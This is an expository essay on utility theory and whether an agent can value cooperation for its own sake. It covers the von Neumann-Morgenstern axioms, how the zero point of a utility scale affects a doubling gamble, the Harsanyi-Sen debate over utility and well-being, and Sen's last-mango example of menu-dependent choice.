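# Utility functions and human values: can an agent value cooperation for its own sake?

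## What a utility function is and what it is not

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and wants. Its main tool is the utility function, which assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists use utility functions to model shoppers and investors, but they intend the theory to cover any agent with consistent preferences, including people who value keeping promises or working with others for their own sake.

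Suppose Ruth says she values cooperation for its own sake. She would rather build a boat with her neighbour than build it alone, even if the boat, the hours and the cost were the same. A decision theorist tells her that a utility function can easily include this value by assigning a higher number to "built together" than to "built alone". Whether this captures what Ruth said depends on where the numbers come from and what they represent.

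### The four axioms

Nobody can measure Ruth's utilities directly, so the theorist starts from her preferences, including her preferences between gambles. A ≻ B means that she prefers A to B, A ∼ B means that she is indifferent between them, and A ≿ B means that one or the other holds. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a representation theorem, a proof that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. The theorem relies mainly on four axioms.

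- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A. Offered tea or coffee, Ruth prefers one of them or does not mind which.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. If she prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries, she prefers cherries to strawberries.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. If she prefers $100 to $10 and $10 to slow fatal torture, then some chance of torture is small enough that she would run it for the $100.
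- Independence: A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above 0. If she prefers a boat to a bicycle, she prefers "boat on heads, nothing on tails" to "bicycle on heads, nothing on tails".

Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* list a fifth condition, reduction, which requires the agent to be indifferent between two gambles that give the same prizes with the same overall chances, however many stages each gamble has. Other presentations build this into the notion of a lottery. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman points out that reduction excludes a taste for gambling itself, and he sees nothing irrational in such a taste. An agent who cares about how she gets her prize, and not only about which prize she gets, is therefore hard to fit into the formalism.

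The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. She starts with A, pays to swap it for C, pays again for B, and pays again for A, so she ends with her original stamp and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that some payment for a preferred swap is always worth making, whatever she has already paid. It also gives less support to the transitivity of indifference. Given 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one grain of sugar more than the last, a drinker who cannot taste a one-grain difference may be indifferent between every adjacent pair and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

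Continuity matters more for someone like Ruth than the torture example suggests. Suppose no sum of money would persuade her to take any risk of breaking her word. She prefers keeping it and gaining $20 to keeping it and gaining $10, and prefers either to breaking it. But she would choose the sure $10 over any gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes, however good the odds. Her preferences violate continuity, so no single utility function of von Neumann's kind can represent them. People who call a value absolute may mean something like this, though I suspect most of them do take small risks with it. Critics of completeness, another of the conditions, doubt that a rational agent must be able to rank everything.

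### From preferences to numbers

At the start of the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that people's choices reveal only how they rank their options. If Ruth picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, we can assign the drinks utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 100, 0 and −8. Schwarz explains why this was a problem for expected utility. If Ruth must choose between coffee for certain and an even chance of tea or milk, the two options tie at 2 on the first set of numbers, but on the second the gamble is worth 46 and the coffee 0. If both sets are equally correct, the rule "choose the option with the higher expected utility" doesn't settle whether she should take the gamble.

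Preferences between gambles supply what the bare ranking lacks. Let Ruth's best outcome be the boat built together, and give it utility 1. Let her worst be that the neighbour walks off with the timber, and give it utility 0. Building alone lies in between. Now offer her a choice between building alone for certain and a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. When p is tiny she takes the sure thing, and when p is close to 1 she gambles. Somewhere between she does not mind which she gets, and at that point

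U(alone) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If the balance falls at p = 0.8, building alone has utility 0.8.

The outcomes used as end points, with utilities 0 and 1, need not be the worst and best possible. If a new outcome is better than the old best, let x be the chance at which a gamble between the new outcome and the old worst is exactly as good as the old best for certain. Then x × U(new) = 1, so U(new) = 1/x. If x is 1/2, for example, the new outcome has utility 2. If a new outcome is worse than the old worst, let x be the chance of the old best at which a gamble between the old best and the new outcome is exactly as good as the old worst for certain. Then 0 = x + (1 − x) × U(new), so U(new) = −x/(1 − x).

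All this assumes that Ruth maximises expected utility, which may look circular. Schwarz replies that we are using the principle to infer wants from choices rather than predict choices from wants, and that measuring any hidden quantity requires some assumption about how it affects what we observe. The assumption can also fail. If an agent violates continuity, there may be no probability p at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the sure outcome.

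The theorem also determines Ruth's utility function up to the choice of zero point and unit. If U represents her preferences, so does aU + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale. Ratios of differences are the same on every scale. For Ruth, the step from the worst outcome to building alone is four times the step from building alone to building together, and that stays true if we multiply every number by 100 and add 7. The size of a "utilon", an informal name for one unit of utility, depends on the scale chosen, and Ruth's utilons can't be converted into her neighbour's. The theorem doesn't settle whether the differences also measure how strongly she values things, apart from her attitude to gambles.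 The Encyclopedia.com article *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* holds that this utility is cardinal only with respect to lotteries.

The lotteries so far had known odds, but nobody knows the odds that a neighbour will turn up on Saturday. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and Leonard Savage more influentially in 1954, showed how to derive probabilities from preferences as well. In Savage's theory, the agent ranks acts, each of which has a consequence in every possible state of the world. If her ranking obeys his axioms, she ranks each act A by the sum of P(S) × u(A(S)) over all states S, where P is a probability function representing her degrees of belief and u is a utility function. Her ranking determines P uniquely, and determines u once someone picks a zero and a unit. In Ramsey's version, if Ruth is indifferent between a sure outcome a and a bet that pays b if the neighbour comes and c if he does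 not, then her degree of belief that he will come is (U(a) − U(c)) / (U(b) − U(c)). The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* gives the usual caution that she need only choose as if she were doing these sums. Schwarz adds that some of Savage's axioms are conditions that nobody could seriously regard as demands of rationality.

### Three readings of "utility"

The word "utility" is older than the theorems. Jeremy Bentham and the economists who followed him used it to mean pleasure, or the balance of pleasure over pain, and thought people preferred whatever gave them more of it. After Pareto and von Neumann, theorists started from preferences and constructed the function to fit them. Some writers still use the word in the older sense, and a third sense has since developed.

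On the most minimal reading, utility only summarises preferences. Hausman imagines an agent, Jill, who lists her options on lined paper, with better ones in higher rows, and then numbers the rows. A banana has more utility than an apple because she ranks it higher, so its utility is not her reason for choosing it. Utilities derived from preferences among gambles carry more information than row numbers, but they are still an index. Someone who "maximises utility" is choosing the option she ranks highest, not accumulating anything. The ranking reflects everything that bears on the choice. In ordinary speech, Bonnie would prefer to go out with her friends but stays in because she promised to babysit. An economist would say that, given the promise, she prefers to stay in. This does not imply that she enjoys babysitting, because the economist uses "prefer" for her ranking once all her reasons,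 including the promise, are counted.

Others use "utility" to mean well-being. Schwarz warns against slipping into this usage by accident. A mother may take on hardship for her children, and a soldier may knowingly choose a painful death to save her comrades. Perhaps such people always expect to be better off, but showing this would take psychological evidence, not just a definition of "utility". And if utility meant welfare, we would have to say that the soldier chose badly by her own standards, when the only unusual thing about her is what she wants. The same distinction applies to Ruth, who never claimed that cooperating was good for her.

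In a third use, utility is a cause, something in the agent's mind that moves her. Schwarz leans this way. For him, utility measures how far an agent is motivated to bring an outcome about, and her motives include bodily cravings, moral commitments and the kind of person she wants to be. He admits that one number hides a lot of psychology, but he uses one because an agent has to make a single choice, so her motives must somehow be weighed against one another. For Hausman, preferences cause choices, and utility is an index of those preferences. Both oppose the view, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, that choice defines preference. Romeo drinks poison when he could have eloped with Juliet because he falsely believes she is dead, not because he prefers death to eloping. Similarly, watching Ruth build a boat with her neighbour does not settle whether she values cooperating, since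 she may be doing it because she believes he would gossip if she refused.

### Ends and means

To value something for its own sake is to value it apart from anything further it brings about. Philosophers call such a value intrinsic or terminal, and call a value instrumental if it depends on consequences. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the distinction in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* with a man whose sister has pneumonia. The man's utility is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. She lives with probability 0.9 if he gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he doesn't, so these are also the expected utilities of his two choices. Penicillin is not in his utility function. If he came to believe that it would kill her, he would fight to keep it from her, even though his utilities would be the same.

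We can test this in Ruth's case by changing what she believes about the consequences of cooperating (the neighbour is no faster, nobody will hear of it, he will never return the favour). If she still prefers to cooperate, her preference looks terminal. A terminal preference need not override all others. The brother in Yudkowsky's example would let his sister die if saving her meant that a black hole swallowed the Earth, even though he valued her life for itself.

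In this model, utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility to actions. Cooperating is something Ruth does, so if the outcome is described only as "a boat", its utility can't reflect the value she places on cooperating. The theorist therefore has to include in the description the fact that the two of them built the boat together. Hausman takes from the economist Kenneth Arrow the rule that such descriptions must include "everything that matters to the agent", which permits this addition.

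An agent that maximizes expected utility is pursuing the outcomes it values, not expected utility itself. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who argues that a mother helps her son only for the sake of her own happiness. When asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she did it because of the importance she attached to that decision. This reply confuses the utility of an outcome with the expected utility of an act. Saving her son had the highest expected utility for her because she wanted him alive.

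Nor does a terminal value have to work like a fixed bonus. Schwarz describes an agent who ultimately cares about two things, being free from pain and being admired, and gives these utilities:

| | Admired | Not admired |
|---|---|---|
| Free from pain | 5 | 0 |
| In pain | 1 | −5 |

Admiration is worth 5 to this agent when life is painless and 6 when it is not. Ruth could likewise value cooperation more in a lean year than in a good one, or more with a friend than with a stranger.

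The axioms don't limit what may go in such a table. David Hume wrote that it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. The formal theory is consistent with his view to that extent, since it constrains how preferences fit together but not what they are about. Jeffrey's version, which assigns utilities to propositions, leaves basic desires just as free. Hausman's Peter may prefer a side dish of mouse droppings to carrots, and his preferences conflict only if he also prefers being healthy. Some philosophers think this far too permissive. Derek Parfit imagined a man indifferent to anything that would happen to him on a future Tuesday, and it is hard to call that man rational however consistent he is. But the same permissiveness means that if Ruth values cooperating for its own sake, the axioms give no ground for objecting.

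### What the theorem does not prove

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that no representation theorem can define degrees of belief and desire or prove that we ought to maximise expected utility, though philosophers have tried to use them for both.

They object to the first view on the grounds that something can be represented as having traits it lacks. A bank machine, for example, can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. Or suppose a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger but still acts to keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, though they no longer describe what he wants. One could reply that this case is impossible because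 desires and preferences can't diverge in this way, but that is an extra assumption about psychology that doesn't follow from the theorem.

If the assumption that people maximise utility is empirical, the evidence for it is poor. People will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that subjects reliably violate independence, and other experiments found violations of transitivity. One can always save the theory by including every habit and impulse in the utility function, but utility then becomes whatever is left of preference once belief is taken out, and the claim that people maximise it is trivial. If the assumption is instead a definition, so that "utility" means whatever the theorem assigns, then everyone who has utilities maximises them automatically, and there is no point in recommending that they do.

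The second job fails for a related reason. If our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, it follows that we ought to be representable as maximisers of expected utility, but not that we ought to be maximisers. Meacham and Weisberg imagine Jones, for whom drinking a glass of aged single malt has the highest expected utility, but who pours it down the sink. So long as his preferences match those of some possible puritan who maximises expected utility, he has broken no rule that the argument established. To show that he has, the argument needs a further premise, that the utility function the theorem delivers is the agent's true one. Schwarz lists this premise separately when setting out the same argument.

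The objection seems right to me, though it damages some readings of utility more than others. It is serious for anyone who thinks the theorem identifies a cause in Ruth's head. Someone who wanted only a summary of her preferences loses little, but he can no longer claim that the theorem justifies anything. "Choose as if you maximised expected utility" now means only "satisfy the axioms", and he needs some other reason to think that she should satisfy them. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to argue for such norms as people argue in ethics, by weighing their pros and cons and checking them against considered judgements about cases.

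## A gamble on doubling what you value

We can test the advice to maximise expected utility on a case where it seems reckless. A stranger who always keeps his promises offers Ruth a choice between keeping her life as it is and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling everything she values and a 40% chance of losing it all. If her present life is worth 1 and total loss is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, so it seems she must accept. Many people would refuse, and it is hard to say what mistake they would be making.

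### What gets doubled

Suppose the stranger means to double Ruth's utility in von Neumann's sense, with total loss at 0 and her present life at 1. The prize then has utility 2, which means that she is indifferent between her present life and a gamble with a 50% chance of the prize and a 50% chance of total loss. Anyone who is indifferent at 50% prefers the gamble at 60%, so Ruth accepts by definition. If she thinks it over and still refuses, the prize does not have utility 2, though it may double something else about her life.

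The stranger might instead double something that Ruth can judge without thinking about gambles, such as how happy she is or how much her life contains of what she cares about. Call this quantity v, and say it is 1 now, 2 if she wins and 0 if she loses. If she always prefers more of it, her utility must rise with v, but the axioms don't require the two to be equal. Suppose her utility is the square root of v. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85, which is less than her current 1, so she refuses. Her preferences still satisfy every axiom. She would accept if the chance of winning were above 1/√2, or about 71%.

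The square root is only an example. If utility is v raised to some power a, Ruth refuses the 60% gamble whenever a is below about 0.74, so she doesn't have to be extraordinarily cautious to refuse. Setting utility equal to v has consequences that few people would accept. If the stranger made the same offer every morning, Ruth would take it every time. Ten gambles accepted in advance have an expected utility of about 6.2 but only a 0.6% chance of leaving her with anything.

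### Where zero is

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the only convention in measuring length is the choice of unit, so a pencil twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. With utility, the zero is arbitrary too, so the result of doubling depends on where we put it. If we add 10 to all of Ruth's utilities, total loss becomes 10 and her present life 11. Doubling 11 gives 22, which is 12 on the old scale, far better than the original prize of 2. If we instead subtract 1 from the original utilities, her present life is worth 0, and doubling that leaves her no better off.

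*Terminology suggestion*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, recommends saying "degrees utility" rather than "utils", because "utils" sound like a substance that one can add up or double. *Pinpointing Utility* asks how awesome it would be for a wizard to turn you into a whale, and answers "10.3 Awesomes". That number means nothing until we know the numbers for other outcomes.

Ruth's choice can be stated without referring to the zero point. She should accept if 0.6 times the gain from winning is greater than 0.4 times the drop from losing, or equivalently, if the gain is more than two-thirds of the drop. When the stranger doubles utility measured from total loss, the gain and the drop are both 1, so she accepts. With the square root, the gain is 0.41 and the drop is 1, so she refuses.

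The claim that Ruth accepts by definition therefore relies on giving total loss a utility of exactly 0. Suppose she puts zero at a life barely worth living and losing everything below that, at −1. Doubling her utility still takes her from 1 to 2, but the gamble is now worth 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is less than the 1 she has now. She refuses, even though the stranger is offering to double her utility and she maximises its expected value.

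### Utilons and hedons

In 2009, contributors to LessWrong argued about a similar offer, in which you may draw cards from a deck for as long as you like. Each card has a 90% chance of doubling your utility and a 10% chance of killing you. If death counts as 0 and the first card is worth drawing, then so is every later one. At one card a second, you would have a 99.8% chance of dying within a minute.

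One contributor thought that the puzzle mixed up two things, which he called hedons and utilons. A hedon is a unit of pleasure. The LessWrong Wiki's *Hedon* entry gives 3 hedons for an ice cream and 15 for solving a very hard logic puzzle, but says there is no standard way of assigning such numbers. A utilon was meant to be a unit of what a person values, whether or not they feel it. To separate the two, he imagined a bargain that would double your pleasure, kill five strangers in a distant country and then erase your memory of agreeing. Anyone who cared only about pleasure would accept, but he would not. Similarly, a reader who learns that a factory fire killed 1,000 people rather than 100 does not feel ten times worse, though she may judge the fire ten times as bad.

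These examples show that people value things other than pleasure, but they don't resolve the problem of the deck of cards, because one can ask about doubling utilons too. Other contributors then noticed that people were using "utilon" in two ways. Some defined it by preferences over gambles, which made utilons the same as von Neumann's utility. Others used it for how far a whole history of the world meets a person's values. Only the second meaning resembles v in Ruth's case, since one could in principle judge a history by that standard without considering any gamble.

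If utilons measure how well a history meets an agent's values, she can draw some cards and then stop. One contributor supposed that her utility is the natural logarithm of v + 1, where v is 1 at the start and 0 if she dies. Drawing the first card gives an expected utility of 0.9 × ln 3, about 0.99, and declining it gives ln 2, about 0.69, so she draws. After nine wins, v is 512. Drawing again would give 0.9 × ln 1025, about 6.239, and stopping gives ln 513, about 6.240, so she stops. If v had started at 1,000, she would not have drawn any cards.

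Another participant objected that the deck was supposed to test the theory. If a person would reject the offer on careful reflection, whatever utility function we assign her, then no utility function represents her preferences and the advice to maximise expected utility is wrong for her. The reply was that someone whose preferences fit no utility function has no utility to double, so the offer to her is meaningless. This reply works if "utility" is meant in von Neumann's sense. The deck does count against advising people to maximise expected pleasure, or the expected amount of anything else measured separately from their preferences, but the axioms don't imply that advice.

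Fisher (1918), in *Is "Utility" the Most Suitable Term for the Concept It is Used*, complained that "utility" misled beginners, who could not see why an overcoat was no more useful than a necklace. He proposed "wantability", measured in "wantabs". Von Neumann and Morgenstern kept the word "utility". According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *What's in a name*, Morgenstern thought this somewhat unfortunate, because it suggested a link with earlier economics that did not exist, but they could not think of a better label. Paul Samuelson and William Baumol took them to be claiming that they could measure the utility of the older economists. According to *Lessons from economics*, many moral philosophers have unthinkingly taken a bad lesson from economics, which is to use "utility" to mean a person's good or well-being.

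### Harsanyi and his critics

Whether gambles measure how good things are for people matters a great deal to utilitarianism, which judges states of affairs by the sum of everyone's well-being. Bentham said to add up the good and bad effects on each person, but gave no argument for adding them. The philosopher Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, explains how the economist John Harsanyi tried to provide such an argument from the 1950s onwards.

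His Aggregation Theorem concerns a fixed group of people and the lotteries over what might happen to them. It assumes that, for each person, we can rank the lotteries by how good they are for that person, and that we can also rank them by how good they are overall. All these rankings obey the axioms of expected utility. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Harsanyi showed that we can then choose the scales of the individual utility functions so that the overall ranking orders every lottery p by

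W(p) = Σᵢ Σₓ p(x) uᵢ(x),

where uᵢ(x) is person i's utility in outcome x. In words, we work out each person's expected utility and add up the results. His Impartial Observer Theorem arrives at a sum of utilities by a different route, from the preferences of someone who has an equal chance of turning out to be any member of the society.

To get from here to utilitarianism, Harsanyi had to treat these utilities as amounts of well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he had given no reason to. A person's utilities put sure outcomes in the right order, but so do their squares and square roots, and one of those might be her well-being instead. Suppose that everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives two people 16 and 0 units of well-being, and another gives them 9 and 4. A utilitarian prefers the first, because its total is 16 rather than 13. Harsanyi's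 formula adds the square roots, which come to 4 and 5, so it ranks the second policy higher, as would a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

Harsanyi answered that Sen was playing with words. He argued that if we judge policies by adding up people's von Neumann utilities, we have no reason to refuse to call those utilities their welfare. He called the refusal a "camouflage operation". Sen thought he could assign numbers to welfare by introspection, without using gambles. Greaves reports that most writers on the question side with Sen and Weymark.

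### Greaves's defence

Greaves thinks that the critics are asking a question without a definite answer. Someone moving cube-shaped packages through doorways might ask whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the face area or volume. Ordinary talk about size settles which of two cubes is bigger, but not what "twice as big" means. She suggests that "well-being" was like this before decision theory. People broadly agreed on which lives were better for those who lived them, but nothing in their use of the word fixed how much better.

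If that is so, Harsanyi didn't change the subject. He gave a vague word a more exact meaning, as physicists did when they decided whether "mass" should mean rest mass or relativistic mass, and then proved something about well-being in that sense. (Greaves grants a separate objection, that utilities taken from each person's own ranking can't be compared between people, so that the theorem yields at most a weighted sum.)

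Her argument would fail if "well-being" already referred to some other scale, so she looks for scales that don't depend on gambles. If well-being is happiness, one could count the steps between two levels, if there are finitely many. Or happiness might depend on something in the brain with its own natural measure, such as how fast certain neurons fire. A third way is to split a life into parts such as health, housing and education, and add up their values. This works only if the value of each part is independent of the others, which isn't true of these parts.

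Greaves then asks which scale best fits what people have said about well-being. A scale that counts steps of happiness might put many steps between two states that everyone regards as nearly equal. The gamble-based scale comes from judgements about which lotteries are better for a person, so it is at least connected with how much a change matters. She tentatively concludes that "well-being" either referred to the gamble-based scale all along or was indeterminate between it and other scales.

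Greaves seems right that much of the quarrel is verbal. If Harsanyi and Sen accepted the same rankings of lotteries, they would choose the same policies, whatever they called the utility numbers. But her defence establishes less than Harsanyi wanted. If it is indeterminate whether "twice as big" refers to side length or volume, choosing one meaning doesn't refute someone who chooses the other. Sen could likewise define "well-being" as the square of von Neumann utility, and Harsanyi's theorem would then support prioritarianism. Greaves accepts that, if "well-being" was indeterminate, the old utilitarian doctrine was at best neither true nor false.

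Greaves's proposal also has trouble with something Ruth might say: "On average this gamble would give me more well-being, but it is still a bad gamble for me." People seem to understand this sentence, and some would agree with it, but it is a contradiction if well-being means von Neumann utility for the person concerned. Greaves allows a new definition to settle questions that older usage left open, but not to make a false claim true. She therefore has to say that older usage left open whether anyone could reasonably be cautious about well-being itself. Her point about how much a change matters doesn't help, because rankings of lotteries reflect both how much the outcomes matter and how one should treat risk, and Ruth is trying to separate the two.

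The case for a separate scale would be stronger if someone could say what that scale measures. We can call one rod twice as long as another because two copies of the shorter one, laid end to end, match the longer. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) looks for a similar operation for well-being, and considers joining stretches of a life over time, or whole lives led side by side or one after another. If two equally good decades were together worth twice as much as one, we could define "twice" without gambles. But a second decade just like the first might add less value, and we would need some way to tell whether it did.

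### Valuing one thing twice as much

Suppose Ruth says that she values having a boat twice as much as she values building it with her neighbour. Her earlier utilities were 0 for losing the timber, 0.8 for building alone and 1 for building together, so the steps are 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of four to one. If the strength of her values is the square of her utility, the three outcomes are at 0, 0.64 and 1. These numbers fit exactly the same choices, but the steps are now 0.64 and 0.36, a ratio of about 1.8 to one.

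If Ruth means "twice" as a claim about gambles, she can check it. She would have to be indifferent between building alone for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of building together and a one-third chance of losing the timber. In fact she would need an 80% chance of building together, so on that reading she is wrong about herself. She may still be nearly right about how strongly she values the two things, if she can say how else she is comparing them. She could compare the hours she would give up for each, though giving up an hour may be harder when she is already tired. But her neighbour couldn't infer from that comparison how much she would risk for his company.

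## The guest who will not take the last mango

After dinner at her neighbour's, Ruth is offered a basket of fruit. She takes a mango if there are two, but takes nothing if there is only one, though she would enjoy it just as much. Plenty of people behave like this and nobody calls them irrational, but no assignment of utilities to pieces of fruit can describe her choices.

The example is Amartya Sen's, though he sometimes told it with apples. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, write his case as a pair of choices from menus, where a menu is the set of options available. Let x be taking nothing, y the first mango and z the second, and let C(S) be what Ruth chooses from menu S. Then

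C({x, y, z}) = {y} and C({x, y}) = {x}.

These choices break Chernoff's condition, or condition α, which requires an agent who chooses an option from a larger menu to choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. Ruth chooses y when z is there and rejects it when z is gone. Her first choice requires u(y) ≥ u(x), and her second requires u(x) > u(y).

Ruth violates an assumption that Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls context independence, which says that adding or removing options never changes how the agent ranks x against y. He points out that economists typically state only completeness and transitivity as axioms, but also rely on context independence whenever they use preferences to explain or predict choices. Von Neumann's independence axiom isn't relevant here, because Ruth's choices involve no gambles.

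### The menu and the chooser

Menus can also influence choices in a less puzzling way, by giving the chooser information. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 book on game theory, a diner who can have steak or fish orders the fish. The waiter then says that frogs' legs and fried snails are also available, and the diner switches to steak. He knows that only good restaurants serve snails, and he wants steak only from a kitchen that can cook it. In a similar case from Sen, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home on hearing that the acquaintance is also offering cocaine.

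Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, say that these people have menu-dependent information. The diner cares about the quality of his steak, which we can describe without mentioning the menu, and the menu gives him evidence about it. Decision theory can already handle this by distinguishing what people choose from what they care about. In the tea example, Bossert and Suzumura suppose that the visitor prefers tea in a house without cocaine to staying at home, and prefers staying at home to tea in a house with cocaine. The visitor learns which kind of house it is only from the second invitation.

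Ruth already knows everything she needs to know about the mango. She cares whether it is the last one, which depends on what else is in the basket. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this a menu-dependent criterion. A diner who knew from the start that the kitchen was excellent would order steak from the short menu too, but no further fact about the fruit itself would lead Ruth to take it.

Choices can also depend on who is choosing, which Sen calls chooser dependence. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he describes a guest at a garden party who sees at once which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host told her to sit in it, but when left to choose for herself, she sits somewhere else. The chairs and her opinion of them are the same in both cases. The same is true of Ruth and the mango. She would happily eat the last one if her neighbour pressed it on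 her, and she minds that it is the last one only if she takes it herself.

### Why she leaves it

Sen gives four explanations of the guest's behaviour at the garden party, and each could also explain Ruth's. She may want a reputation for being considerate that will benefit her later. She may think it morally wrong to take the best thing and leave others without it. The act of taking may itself make her worse off, for instance because she dislikes the looks she gets as she reaches for the basket. Or she may follow a rule of politeness without thinking about reputation, comfort or ethics.

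All four produce the same choices at dinner but different ones elsewhere. Suppose Ruth is alone in the room and nobody has counted the fruit. If she cares only about her reputation or about being stared at, she will take the mango. If she thinks it wrong to deprive the other guests, she will leave it, unless she learns that they are all allergic to mangoes. If she follows the rule out of habit, she may leave it even after learning about the allergies.

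The explanations also differ in how much they challenge the theory. If Ruth is protecting her reputation, taking the last mango would lose her future invitations, which is an ordinary consequence. If she dislikes the looks, the utility function has to cover how she gets the fruit as well as whether she gets it, but a theorist could still treat utility as her well-being. Moral duty and rule-following don't fit that reading, because Ruth may leave the mango even if she thinks she would be better off taking it, which Sen calls commitment. Rule-following also raises doubt about whether she is ranking outcomes at all.

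### Writing the menu into the outcome

Sen's repair is to change what the utilities attach to. A culmination outcome is the end result alone, such as who has which piece of fruit. A comprehensive outcome also includes how the result came about, including who chose and from what. Ruth's preferences over comprehensive outcomes might be these, where only the order of the numbers matters:

| Comprehensive outcome | Utility |
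|---|---|
| Ruth takes a mango and leaves another | 2 |
| The host gives Ruth the last mango | 2 |
| Ruth takes nothing | 1 |
| Ruth takes the last mango | 0 |

Ruth now maximises utility at both dinners. She also no longer violates condition α, because "the last mango" is a different option from "a mango", and the larger menu did not contain it. Describing one option as two is called redescription. The theorist also used redescription to include building the boat with her neighbour in Ruth's utility function, by adding "together" to the description of the outcome.

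Bhattacharyya and colleagues limit the number of new options by splitting an option only where the agent's criterion requires it. Suppose Ruth's criterion is whether she is taking the last fruit of its kind. Then taking a mango from a basket of two and taking one from a basket of nine count as the same option, and taking the only mango counts as a different one. Even after this redescription, Ruth would violate condition α if she took a mango from the basket of nine but refused one from the basket of two.

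If Ruth is following a rule, it may be more natural to describe her as limiting her own options. Let K(S) be the part of menu S that her rule permits. She first sets aside everything outside K(S), then picks what she likes best from K(S). Sen proved that a preference can always replace such a constraint, provided that the preference may vary with the menu. For each menu, this "as if" preference keeps her ranking of the permitted options and places every forbidden option below all of them. Someone who maximises it over the whole menu chooses exactly what Ruth chooses under her rule.

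A single ranking sometimes works for every menu. A vegetarian's rule forbids the same dishes everywhere, so we can always rank meat last, below going hungry. Ruth's rule forbids a mango in one basket and permits it in another, so her "as if" ranking must put the mango below taking nothing at the first dinner and above it at the second. To describe her choices with one fixed utility function, we again have to count the last mango as a separate option.

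Sen did not think that this formal equivalence explained the behaviour. Ruth wants the last mango and is holding back, but the "as if" preference ranks it below taking nothing. If the host says "do finish them", her rule no longer applies and she acts on the preference she already had. Someone who knew only the "as if" ranking could not predict this, because that ranking combines the rule with her liking for mangoes. However, treating the rule as a constraint makes politeness absolute, and few people would faint from hunger rather than take the last mango. A utility function can represent this by ranking the last mango below taking nothing for a guest who has eaten, and above it for one who is starving.

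Bossert and Suzumura develop the alternative in which Ruth keeps one preference for all menus and a norm excludes some options. They represent the norm as a list of pairs, each a menu and an option that may not be chosen from it. Ruth's list has one entry, the smaller menu paired with y. When she takes no mango from that menu, her choice doesn't show how she ranks a mango against taking nothing, because the norm left her no other option. They prove that, given the norm, one preference relation can account for a set of choices exactly when the choices meet the following condition. If w is permitted in a menu, and the agent has somewhere revealed a weak preference for w over each permitted option in that menu, then she must choose w. Without a norm, the list is empty and their theory reduces to the usual one.

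### Can any choice refute the theory?

Redescription worked for Ruth because her reason is easy to understand. But suppose another guest takes a mango only when the number of fruits in the basket is prime. If we say that he prefers "a mango from a prime basket" to nothing, and nothing to "a mango from any other basket", then he too maximises a utility function.

The trick works for every possible pattern of choice. Dietrich and List (2016) show this in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* by replacing each option x with the pair (x, K), where K is the menu it comes from. A mango from one basket and the same mango from another are then different options, so no option ever appears on two menus. Conditions such as α compare choices across menus that share an option, so they can never be violated. If we give utility 1 to each pair the agent chooses and 0 to each pair she rejects, she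 maximises utility whatever she does.

The alternative with norms can be abused in the same way. If the theorist may forbid whatever he likes, he can forbid every option the agent did not choose, and then any choices will fit. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of forbidden pairs so long as it leaves something to choose from each menu. Their theory has content because the norm comes from outside, so we could learn about it from etiquette books or by asking the guests, before looking at what anyone took.

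The problem affects advice as well as prediction. The stamp collector with circular preferences seemed irrational because she paid to end up where she started. If she may redescribe her outcomes, she can answer that a stamp A bought back after owning C and B is different from the stamp A she began with. Her preferences are then transitive, and she paid for a stamp whose history she prefers. That may be true of her, but if every collector can give this answer whatever she cares about, transitivity rules out no preferences, and telling people to satisfy it is pointless. The same worry arises when theorists redescribe the prizes of lotteries.

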